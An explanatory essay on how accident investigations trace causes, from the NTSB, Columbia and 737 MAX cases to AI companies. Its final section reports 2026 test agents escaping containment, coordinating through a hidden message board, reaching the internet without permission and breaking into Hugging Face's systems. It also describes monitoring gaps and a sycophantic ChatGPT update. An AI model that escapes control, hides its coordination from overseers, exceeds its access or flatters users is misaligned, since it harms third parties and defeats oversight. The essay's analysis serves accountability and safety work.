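The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the midair collision near Washington D.C. begins with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review it, and not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also lists the air traffic system's reliance on visual separation to keep traffic moving, followed by failures by the crew, the tower and the Army. The airlines' scheduling is among the contributing factors. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying at or below the route's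 altitude limits would keep them clear of airliners. News organisations summarised the statement differently. Michigan Public's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington D.C* (2026) reported that the board had not identified a single cause, while CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* gave the separation of helicopter routes as the probable cause.

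Of the 50 recommendations, 33 went to the FAA and eight to the Army. The other nine went to bodies within the defence and transport departments and to a technical standards organisation. None went to an airline, even though the board had listed scheduling as a contributing factor, because it asked the FAA to regulate schedules instead. That is sensible if no airline would cut its flights while its competitors kept theirs, but it means the airlines don't have to account for their schedules until the FAA acts.

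The inquiry into liability went ahead separately. In December 2025, a month before the board voted, the Justice Department admitted in a lawsuit by a victim's widow that the government was liable. Its filing relied on the conduct of the controller and the helicopter pilots, which was enough to establish that the government had to pay. Liability hardly depended on where the FAA had drawn the route, although the route's placement mattered a great deal for preventing another collision.

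### What happened to the recommendations

On 11 March 2025, long before its final report, the board urgently recommended closing part of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use for landings. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts altogether.

Progress on recommendations that cost more has been slow. Most aircraft broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, but they aren't required to carry ADS-B In, the equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts. The board had recommended ADS-B In before the collision, and it listed the FAA's failure to act on this among the contributing factors. According to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the board's simulation showed that the equipment would have first warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The helicopter crew had tablets that could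 have warned them 48 seconds before impact, but Army pilots didn't usually watch the tablets on these routes, and their helmets couldn't receive the tablets' audio.

In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a bill requiring ADS-B In. In February 2026 it fell one vote short in the House of Representatives, days after the Pentagon withdrew its support over cost and security. House leaders proposed a different bill, the ALERT Act, and rewrote it after NTSB (2026) told them in a public letter that it did not meet the board's recommendations. The board said the new text would address them, and the House passed it in April by 396 votes to 10. Victims' families objected that the bill relied on technology not yet on the market, which would give companies an excuse to delay.

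Negotiators from both chambers announced an agreed version of the ROTOR Act on 7 December 2026, before either chamber had voted on it. Blair's *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash* (2026) reports that the bill would require ADS-B In by 2031. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says it would also require reviews of helicopter routes and stop the military from using a sensitive-mission exemption on routine flights. The board's independence let it criticise a bill in public and get it changed, but did not let it overrule the Pentagon. Nearly two years after the collision, the main equipment rule was still not law.

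### Root cause analysis in hospitals

American hospitals adopted root cause analysis in the late 1990s, when the Joint Commission, which accredits them, began to require it after the most serious events. A team of hospital staff reconstructs what happened and asks why each step occurred until it reaches a cause the hospital can act on. The team then writes an action plan, usually within about 45 working days.

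Safety specialists rank recommended actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Redesigning a connector so that it can't fit the wrong tube is a strong action. Adding a checklist or extra staff is medium, and retraining or a new policy is weak. In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, Hibbert and colleagues (2018) examined 227 root cause analyses from public health services in the Australian state of Victoria. Of the 1,137 recommendations, 8% were strong, 44% medium and 48% weak, and 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation.

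*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from eight years at an American hospital group. Training was the most common of the 731 proposed solutions, at 20%, and reinforcing an existing policy made up another 15%. The same kinds of event recurred. Neither study shows that the weak actions failed, because the actions were rated by type and not by whether harm fell, and some recurrence is likely in a large hospital group even if its safety is improving. Still, a hospital that keeps retraining people after the same accident should suspect that a lack of training isn't the cause.

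Part of the explanation is who does the analysis. In the sepsis case, the strongest action would be to show the age of the readings on the screen, but the hospital's team can't change the software company's product. The team could recommend restoring the third night nurse, but its members work for the managers who cut the post. Reminding nurses to check their patients is cheap and needs no one's permission. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) describes these difficulties, along with the misleading search for a single root cause and the habit of studying one incident in one organisation at a time.

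### England's framework and its "safe space"

In 2022, NHS England replaced its rules for investigating incidents with the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. Hospitals had previously had to investigate every incident above a threshold of seriousness, normally within 60 working days, which produced many hurried reports. Under the framework, each NHS organisation studies its own pattern of incidents and plans full investigations where it would learn most from them. It can use a quicker method, such as a structured team discussion, for the rest. Some events still require a full investigation, including deaths probably caused by problems in care. Investigators look at equipment, tasks and working conditions as well as people, and they must not use the process to decide blame or liability. Most organisations switched at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much the framework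 itself has reduced harm.

England also has a national investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which has been a statutory body since October 2023. It studies problems that affect many hospitals and sends recommendations to national bodies and others who can act on them. Under a legal protection called "safe space", it may not disclose what people tell it, with narrow exceptions such as a serious and continuing risk to patients. Courts and professional regulators can't use its reports to decide liability unless the High Court allows it. The High Court can also order the release of protected material if the need for justice is strong enough, a test close to the one in Annex 13.

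HSSIB nearly lost its independence. A government review in 2025 recommended moving its work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can take enforcement action against them, and ministers put the change into the Health Bill. The proposal would have kept the safe space, but patient-safety managers doubted that staff would trust it inside a regulator, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). Healthcare Management's *Health Bill risks 'patient safety bonfire', Lib Dems claim* reports that the commission itself warned of a conflict of interest. The government dropped the plan in October 2026, and the health department's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), now describes proposals that preserve HSSIB's current status.

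### Why it worked in aviation, and what AI lacks

Hospitals adopted aviation's method of analysis without most of the conditions that had made it effective, and AI companies could easily do the same.

One condition is that only a few firms build the product. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, so changing one design can make thousands of aircraft safer. AI partly meets this condition, since a few companies build the most capable models, but a vast number of organizations deploy them. If 300 hospitals use the same sepsis tool, their staffing levels and rules about readings will differ, and correcting the software won't correct those.

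Aviation also has good physical evidence. Wreckage stays as it was after the crash, and the law requires airliners to carry recorders built to survive one. An AI company keeps the evidence on its own servers and can update or withdraw the model within days. AI incidents needn't be harder to investigate, because software can record far more than an aircraft does, and the logs from the Tempe car were excellent. But somebody has to require companies to keep such records and hand them over before they know whether the contents will embarrass them.

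The third condition is a regulator that can act. The NTSB cannot close a helicopter route, and its urgent recommendation worked because the FAA closed the route. The FAA also licenses pilots and certifies aircraft, so it can stop either from flying. Most AI systems need no licence. Medical regulators may have authority over the sepsis tool, but an investigator who found a similar fault in an AI agent that manages a company's servers might be able to send a recommendation only to the developer.

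Finally, airlines share an interest in safety because a crash frightens passengers away from all of them, and pilots share the danger because they are on board. By contrast, an AI developer may gain customers when a competitor's product fails. The harm may also fall on people, such as loan applicants, who never chose the product and can't take their business elsewhere. Developers would share more of an interest in safety if they expected one company's accident to bring strict rules for everyone.

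Aircraft also stay in service for decades, so a report that takes a year is still useful, but an AI model may be obsolete by then. Investigators who want their findings to last would do better to focus on how the company tests its models, staffs its night shifts and responds to warnings, since those practices can carry over from one model to the next.

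## How can an investigation trace an accident back to deadlines and commercial pressure?

Deadlines and budgets contribute to accidents by changing people's decisions. An investigator who names a deadline or budget in a report has to show which decisions it changed. This is hard when each decision looked reasonable at the time.

### How organisations drift towards an accident

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) explains how commercial pressure can lead to accidents. It describes work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, the workload becomes unbearable if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures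 tend to move work towards the safety boundary.

People can easily miss this movement. A saving appears in the next budget, but a lost safety margin may have no visible effect, because hazardous systems have several defences and the others still hold when one weakens. Whether one person's shortcut is safe can therefore depend on shortcuts that people in other departments have taken. In the invented AI company from earlier, where one engineer watches thirty test runs overnight, the number might have started at five, and each increase would have saved money without anything going wrong.

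Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. Extra equipment had made the ship heavier, trucks were routinely overloaded, and the company sometimes carried too many passengers. Operations managers had put crews under time pressure and moved the ship to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure. People in separate departments were each trying to save time or money, and none of them could see the whole danger.

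The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how an organisation can come to accept more risk without anyone feeling that they are breaking the rules. She studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986 when rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, but engineers found erosion on earlier flights, analysed it and accepted it, and each safe landing made it easier to accept again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. An investigator who looks only for broken rules would miss this, so investigators also need to check how the definition of an acceptable result changed over time.

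### AcciMap and CAST

Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung developed AcciMap, a diagram that places the decisions and events behind an accident on six levels. Rasmussen's worked example is a truck that ran off a road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply.

| Level | What the map includes |
|---|---|
| Government policy and budgets | National transport policy |
| Regulators and associations | Rules on roads, tank design and dangerous goods |
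| Local government | Road planning, maintenance and budgets |
| Company planning | Transport schedules, staffing, competition, the tank supplier's design practice |
| Events and people's actions | Driving too fast, leaving the road, rupturing the tank |
| Equipment and surroundings | Snow, a narrow road, a boulder at the roadside |

The investigator starts near the bottom of the diagram with the critical event, here the loss of control of a dangerous cargo, and draws arrows connecting it to the conditions that made it possible and the harm that followed. At each decision, the investigator asks what would have happened if it had gone the other way. With a stronger tank, for example, the truck might have left the road without spilling its oil. The investigator traces the tank's design up to the supplier's wish to keep costs down, and the truck's speed up to the company's schedule.

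AcciMap makes it hard to leave out the upper levels, but an analyst can draw an arrow from "competition" to "driving too fast" on very little evidence. The map doesn't show how strong each link is, so the report has to give the evidence for each arrow separately.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) that looks more closely at the people making the decisions. The investigator first defines the harm and the safety limits that should have prevented it, then draws a diagram of the people, organisations and devices responsible for enforcing those limits, which Leveson calls controllers. Downward arrows show instructions and resources, and upward arrows show reports of what is actually happening. For each controller, the investigator asks what it had to enforce, what it did, what information or beliefs guided it, and why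 its action seemed right at the time.

Suppose the AI company's launch had been set for the following Monday, and the head of testing had asked for a second night engineer and been refused. A CAST analysis might look like this:

| Controller | What it had to enforce | What it did | What it knew | Why that seemed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Pause a run if the model might have escaped | Let the run continue | The same alert had been harmless forty times | Pausing would lose eleven hours of work |
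| Head of testing | Provide enough staff and usable alerts | Gave one engineer thirty runs | Staff were overloaded, but nobody had reported an escape | The request for a second engineer had failed |
| Executive in charge of the launch | Allow time for safe testing | Refused the second engineer and kept the date | Weekly reports counted completed runs, not unexamined alerts | Testing looked on schedule, and a competitor was about to release a model |

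The investigator then examines the structure as a whole. In this case, the launch date reached the engineer quickly, but news of the ignored alerts never reached the executive. That doesn't excuse the executive, who had received a request for more staff and could have asked why, but replacing the executive would leave the same gap in the weekly report.

### How the Columbia board established schedule pressure

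On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle *Columbia* took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damage let in hot gas when the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the accident back to the foam's history and to a launch date that was still more than a year away.

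NASA's original specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris. But foam came off on at least 65 of the 79 flights with usable photographs, and managers gradually came to treat it as a maintenance problem. The board used Vaughan's term for this, "normalization of deviance".

NASA planned to launch Node 2, a section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA feared losing the support of the White House and Congress if it missed the date. The date had been realistic when managers set it in 2001. By late summer 2002, delays meant that NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months.

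The board had plenty of evidence of schedule pressure in documents from before the accident. Each month, the shuttle and station managers briefed NASA's administrator, and typically more than half of their slides covered the days left in the Node 2 schedule. An email from September 2002 gave new dates for four other launches but kept 19 February for Node 2. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. In December, the managers' own charts put the most probable launch date between 19 March and 19 April, but the target stayed the same. To meet it, NASA planned to work through holidays, hire a third shift and cut some tests.

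The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* reports that the investigation drew on more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager interviewed denied there was schedule pressure, while the workers all said there was a lot. The board sided with the workers because the documents supported them. If it had interviewed only senior managers, it might have concluded that there was no pressure.

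The investigation then had to connect the date to particular decisions. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster rocket on another shuttle, *Atlantis*. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that somebody had to fix the problem, or show that it was not dangerous, before the next launch. Managers had used that classification every earlier time they noticed foam loss from that part of the tank. This time they assigned the problem as an ordinary "action" due after the next launch, and they later moved the deadline to after *Columbia*'s flight as well.

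A long delay would have kept the space station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit and made NASA miss the Node 2 date. The board concluded that the schedule "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. The caution was justified, because no document recorded a manager choosing the lower classification to save time. The schedule could help to explain why managers departed from their usual practice in October 2002, but not why NASA tolerated foam loss, which it had begun to do long before anyone chose the February date. In 1992, NASA launched a shuttle before resolving a foam anomaly, and later that year it closed another by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk".

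The evidence from *Columbia*'s flight is more direct. Engineers and managers made three requests for images of the damaged wing, but senior managers decided not to obtain them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, asked about the foam mainly because it might delay the next launch. She reviewed the safety argument that managers had accepted in October and called it "lousy" in an email. She had been at the meeting where they accepted it, and the board found that she hadn't questioned it then.

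Schedule pressure wasn't the only explanation. Managers also believed that foam couldn't seriously damage the shuttle and that nobody could repair it in orbit. The board recommended that NASA match its flight schedule to its resources and regularly reassess the risks of meeting deadlines. It considered deadlines an important management tool and did not ask NASA to abolish them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

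Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings from that sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

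The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, often in accusatory language, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, minutes and presentations.

Some of this evidence shows that employees were under pressure without showing that the pressure contributed to the crashes. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the head of the MAX programme called the clock an "excitement generator". After the first flight, the chief engineer received a stock award for work on the programme. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from tests that check whether changes to the electronics have broken anything. To connect that cut to the crashes, an investigator would have to show that the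 lost hours of testing would probably have revealed the danger of MCAS.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and an excessive production rate were endangering safety. Pierson later testified that when he suggested halting production, as the military would, the manager replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. The warning is good evidence of conditions in the factory but weaker evidence about the crashes, because the danger the committee identified in MCAS came from its design, not from careless assembly.

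The stronger evidence concerns pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without training in a simulator, which would have cost its customers time and money. This goal affected several decisions:

- In 2013 managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it could have led to simulator training.
- The same year, employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that calling it new could mean "a greater certification and training impact".
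- In March 2016 managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.
- In 2017 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, worked to talk airlines out of simulator training. One of them was Lion Air.

The 2013 minutes are especially useful because they record the reason for a decision at the time it was made. The committee said it was unclear whether the redesign and the request were coordinated, although their timing in March 2016 is suspicious. It also found that in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance was based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

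Simulator training alone might not have saved either plane, because it might not have covered MCAS if Boeing had still left the software out of the manual. Pilots would have needed to practise recovering from an MCAS failure, and for that Boeing would have had to tell the FAA and the airlines what the software could do. In January 2020, after the crashes, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

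### One pilot on trial

In January 2021 Boeing and the US Justice Department agreed to postpone prosecution of the company on a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines, while $500 million went to the relatives of people who had died and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

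Prosecutors charged Forkner later that year but never charged a senior executive. Forkner's messages made him easy to blame, because in them he had boasted of playing "jedi mind tricks" on an airline and of saving Boeing a "sick amount" of money. At trial, his lawyers said that engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of all four remaining charges after deliberating for less than two hours.

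The House committee condemned Forkner's messages, but attributed his sales tactics to an implied message from management that simulator training threatened the MAX's profits. In September 2016 Boeing had given his team an award for helping to develop the training that didn't need a simulator. The MAX programme's leaders told the committee that they hadn't known about his efforts to pressure airlines, and he did not report to them. The award is still evidence that the company valued the result.

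Boeing's own case lasted much longer. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and that May the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal in December. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the prosecution in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, though he disagreed that this served the public interest. Separately, in 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg paid $1 million to settle civil charges that they had misled investors after the crashes.

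The jury had to decide whether prosecutors had proved that one man committed fraud. The decisions about cost and training involved many other people, so his acquittal doesn't show that commercial pressure had no effect on the MAX. Boeing paid a great deal, but no court held a trial on how its managers made those decisions.

### If pressure is everywhere, does it explain anything?

Finding that a deadline preceded an accident proves very little, because almost every organisation has deadlines and limited money, including those that never have a serious accident. Rasmussen's own theory strengthens this objection, since it treats these pressures as normal. Suppose an AI company releases 20 models and rushes 18 of them to meet a deadline. Even if deadlines had no effect on safety, about 90% of its accidents would still involve a rushed release.

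Investigators can better judge the effect of pressure by comparing decisions made under different amounts of it. The *Columbia* board could compare the classification of foam loss in October 2002 with earlier cases. It also noted that when debris hit *Atlantis* in 1988, NASA promptly told the crew to inspect the damage. That comparison is imperfect because *Columbia*, unlike *Atlantis*, had no robotic arm with a camera. Someone investigating the AI company could compare releases with and without a fixed date to see whether staff skipped more tests when time was short.

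Investigators can also look for a recorded reason, as in Boeing's 2013 minutes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives another example from Chernobyl, where a safety test was postponed for many hours so that the reactor could keep supplying factories trying to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The test then fell to a late shift that did not recognise the danger. An investigator can date and assess that postponement, whereas a finding that the Soviet economy was under pressure would be true but useless.

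A report should therefore name commercial pressure as a contributing factor only if it can identify four things: the decision, the person or body with authority to make it, the alternative they rejected, and how the event would probably have differed if they had chosen it. The investigator also needs evidence that pressure affected the choice. "Competition with Airbus" fails this test because nobody at Boeing could have decided to end it. The decision to describe MCAS as part of an old system meets the first three requirements. Whether it meets the fourth depends on whether closer scrutiny by the FAA would probably have exposed MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

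Showing that a different decision would have changed the outcome is often the hardest part. If NASA had classified the October foam loss as an anomaly, managers might still have closed it with another weak argument, as they had in 1992. Images of *Columbia*'s wing would have made a clearer difference, because they could have revealed the damage while the crew was still in orbit. Even then, the board said only that a rescue or repair might have worked.

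Rasmussen argued that when an organisation has drifted close to the boundary of safe operation, preventing one trigger may only leave another to cause an accident later. Investigators should therefore state whether the alternative would have prevented this event, reduced its harm, or only made similar events less likely. A second night engineer might have caught the escaped model and also made later escapes less likely. A ten-second check of one address might have stopped this escape but left the engineer just as overloaded the next night.

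### What to look for in an AI company

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies reward releases and growth, rush to beat competitors, and often give safety reviewers no power to stop a launch. These are general criticisms, not findings about a particular accident. To test them, an investigator would need records from before the accident and would have to rule out innocent explanations.

| Evidence | What to establish | Innocent explanation to check |
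|---|---|---|
| Launch date | Who set it and why, and whether it moved when testing ran late | Testing had finished, so there was no reason to move it |
| Test time | Days planned, days used, and tests dropped | Automation had made the same tests faster |
| Staffing | Staff requested and approved, and the number of runs or alerts per person | The workload had fallen |
| Bonuses and promotions | Whether anyone would lose money or status by delaying a launch | The terms allowed for safety delays |
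| Waived checks | Who waived each check, and whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the result | The check no longer suited the model |
| Overruled objections | Who objected, who decided, and what reason they gave | New evidence had answered the objection |

A change to a test's pass mark deserves particular attention. Kroll and colleagues describe how an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could cause heavy losses. The bank's risk team responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses of this kind set off the run that destroyed the bank.

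There is much less public evidence about AI companies. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. An unnamed member of the testing team agreed that the time had been squeezed but said it was enough to complete the tests. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

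In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to assess new models, when it had previously allowed months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both accounts could be partly true. An investigator could compare the lists of tests run under the shorter and longer schedules to see whether testers ran the same tests faster or skipped some. Neither account showed that longer testing would have prevented a particular harm.

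On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a detailed explanation published on 2 May, it said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy.

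Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI launched it and later called the decision "the wrong call". It said that in future it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was not numerical.

This explanation covers much of what a report would need. OpenAI decided to launch the update when it could have held it back, which would have spared users those few days of sycophancy. But OpenAI wrote that "we" made the decision, without naming the person or committee responsible, and it didn't mention a deadline. It admitted to overruling its testers' doubts because users liked the product, which may reflect commercial pressure, but it did not admit to rushing. To find out whether the launch date influenced the decision,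 an investigator would need to know when OpenAI had set the date, who could have changed it, and what the company stood to lose from a delay.

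## What did the 2026 inquiries into AI agents' break-ins examine, and what did they leave out?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models, set up the test and employed the people on call, so it was both developer and deployer, and the operators were its own staff. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but some employees had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI let a test run continue in June and restarted testing in July after a two-day stop.

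### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

Most public information about the human decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026. Agents had turned an internal software service into a message board, and staff came across signs of trouble several times.

| Date (2026) | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't | The report records no action |
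| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found an administrator-level compromise of the service | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter controls |
| 7 July | Leaders handling the incident were unaware of the message board | Resumed hacking tests |
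| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, and then stolen credentials, pointed to OpenAI's own agents | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, then told the public on 21 July |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI's own models were responsible | Reported the model family shut down by 23 July, stopped training the main model on 25 July, and shut down one more version on 29 July |

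The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't know about it for a week. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the report, that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July. In the report, it also conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It gave almost no reasons for its staff's decisions because it was still reviewing how they had responded.

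### Judging the on-call staff

The people on call on 27 June are the easiest to blame. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists their decision under the heading "Monitoring alert overridden". The same entry says that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. Those figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators counted messages sent between 8 and 13 July on a second board that agents created after the restart, so nobody on call in June could have seen them. Nguyen and colleagues are criticising managers, but their timeline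 could leave readers thinking that the on-call staff had watched 1,200 agents conspire and done nothing.

It is harder to say how a reasonable responder would have interpreted the evidence available that day. The agents' task was to hack into software, so responders had to expect some activity that looked like an attack, and tracing the alert to the test may have seemed to explain it. But they had also found agents using an internal service as a message board and as a way through the network, which nobody had intended.

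To apply the substitution test, a reviewer would need facts that OpenAI hasn't published. If hacking tests had set off fifty similar alerts that spring and all had been harmless, most responders might have let the run continue. If nobody had ever seen agents leaving each other messages, more of them would probably have stopped it or called someone senior. A reviewer would also benefit from knowing how many people were on call and what OpenAI would have lost by stopping the run.

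It is also unclear who decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff "determined" that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI itself used the word "advised", which suggests that someone else received the advice and could have rejected it. The company has not identified that person.

OpenAI's later changes suggest that the staff had little guidance. Under the new procedure, teams that receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate and clarifying who may pause or end a run. If the on-call staff had no such rules in June, punishing them for their advice would be unfair unless they realised that the agents were out of control and kept quiet. The new rules would be worth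 having even if every responder acted reasonably.

### The restart and the decisions behind it

The decision to resume testing on 7 July, only two days after OpenAI found the administrator-level compromise, deserves more scrutiny than the advice of 27 June. One team had seen the message board in late May, and responders had seen it in June, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about it. The invented AI company in the CAST analysis had the same weakness.

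Those leaders shouldn't be judged with hindsight either. But they had two days, and presumably the authority to ask other teams whether they had seen anything similar. A fair review would find out whether they asked. The leaders have more to explain if they didn't, but if they did and nobody answered, the main problem is how OpenAI's teams share what they see.

The restart is also more closely linked to the harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs that began after it, so the break-in would not have happened when it did if testing had stayed paused. Stopping the June run might have changed little, because OpenAI could have started another a week later. A longer pause in July would have made a lasting difference only if staff had used it well, because the agents got out through a different weakness from the one OpenAI had just fixed. A reviewer could reasonably call the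 restart a contributing factor on this evidence, but would still have to establish who approved it and what else they considered.

Some of the relevant decisions came earlier. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had concentrated them on internal coding work rather than research runs. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is useful evidence about what to change, but OpenAI developed the current system knowing what had gone wrong.

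OpenAI also ran the tests without the safeguards in its commercial products, to measure the models' full ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Somebody chose to keep them in, and to give some agents enough computing time to keep trying for days. OpenAI wrote that its network controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Reviewers should ask who chose that balance, and whether anyone reconsidered it after an internal team saw agents getting onto the internet in May.

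OpenAI responded much more strongly once it knew that the agents had harmed another company. It did not stop the run in June, and it paused testing for about two days in July. After 20 July it blocked the test completely and stopped training the main model. A company that wants to act earlier needs rules based on what the agents are doing. OpenAI is now developing escalation triggers of this kind, which cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

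### Who examined what

OpenAI's investigation had outside help, including from the security firm CrowdStrike, which OpenAI's outside lawyers had hired. A company spokesperson told Fortune that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so it is separate from the managers whose decisions were in question but still part of the organisation.

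METR and Redwood did their own investigation, under terms they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who arranged it | OpenAI | OpenAI asked for it; the investigators took no payment |
| Dates covered | 20 April to 29 July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Access | Its own systems, records and staff | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and nine researchers |
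| Control over publication | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Main exclusions | A full review of how staff responded | Origins of the behaviour in training, effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes |

METR and Redwood could examine a period that included the June alert, the July compromise and the restart, but none of their seven agreed questions was about why people had made the decisions they did. Six were about the models' instructions, their actions and the models themselves. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misconduct. The investigators found that it had, partly because many of the tasks were impossible. That answer involves human choices, but it could direct attention to the outsiders who created the test, even though OpenAI chose to use it and launched tens of thousands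 of agents at once.

The investigators said they couldn't run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to analyse it. They warned that Sol made mistakes, tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view, and might have misled them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called this method "laughably unacceptable" if the models really were scheming. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. The original plan was two days on site, and Wijk and colleagues wrote that both later visits substantially deepened their understanding.

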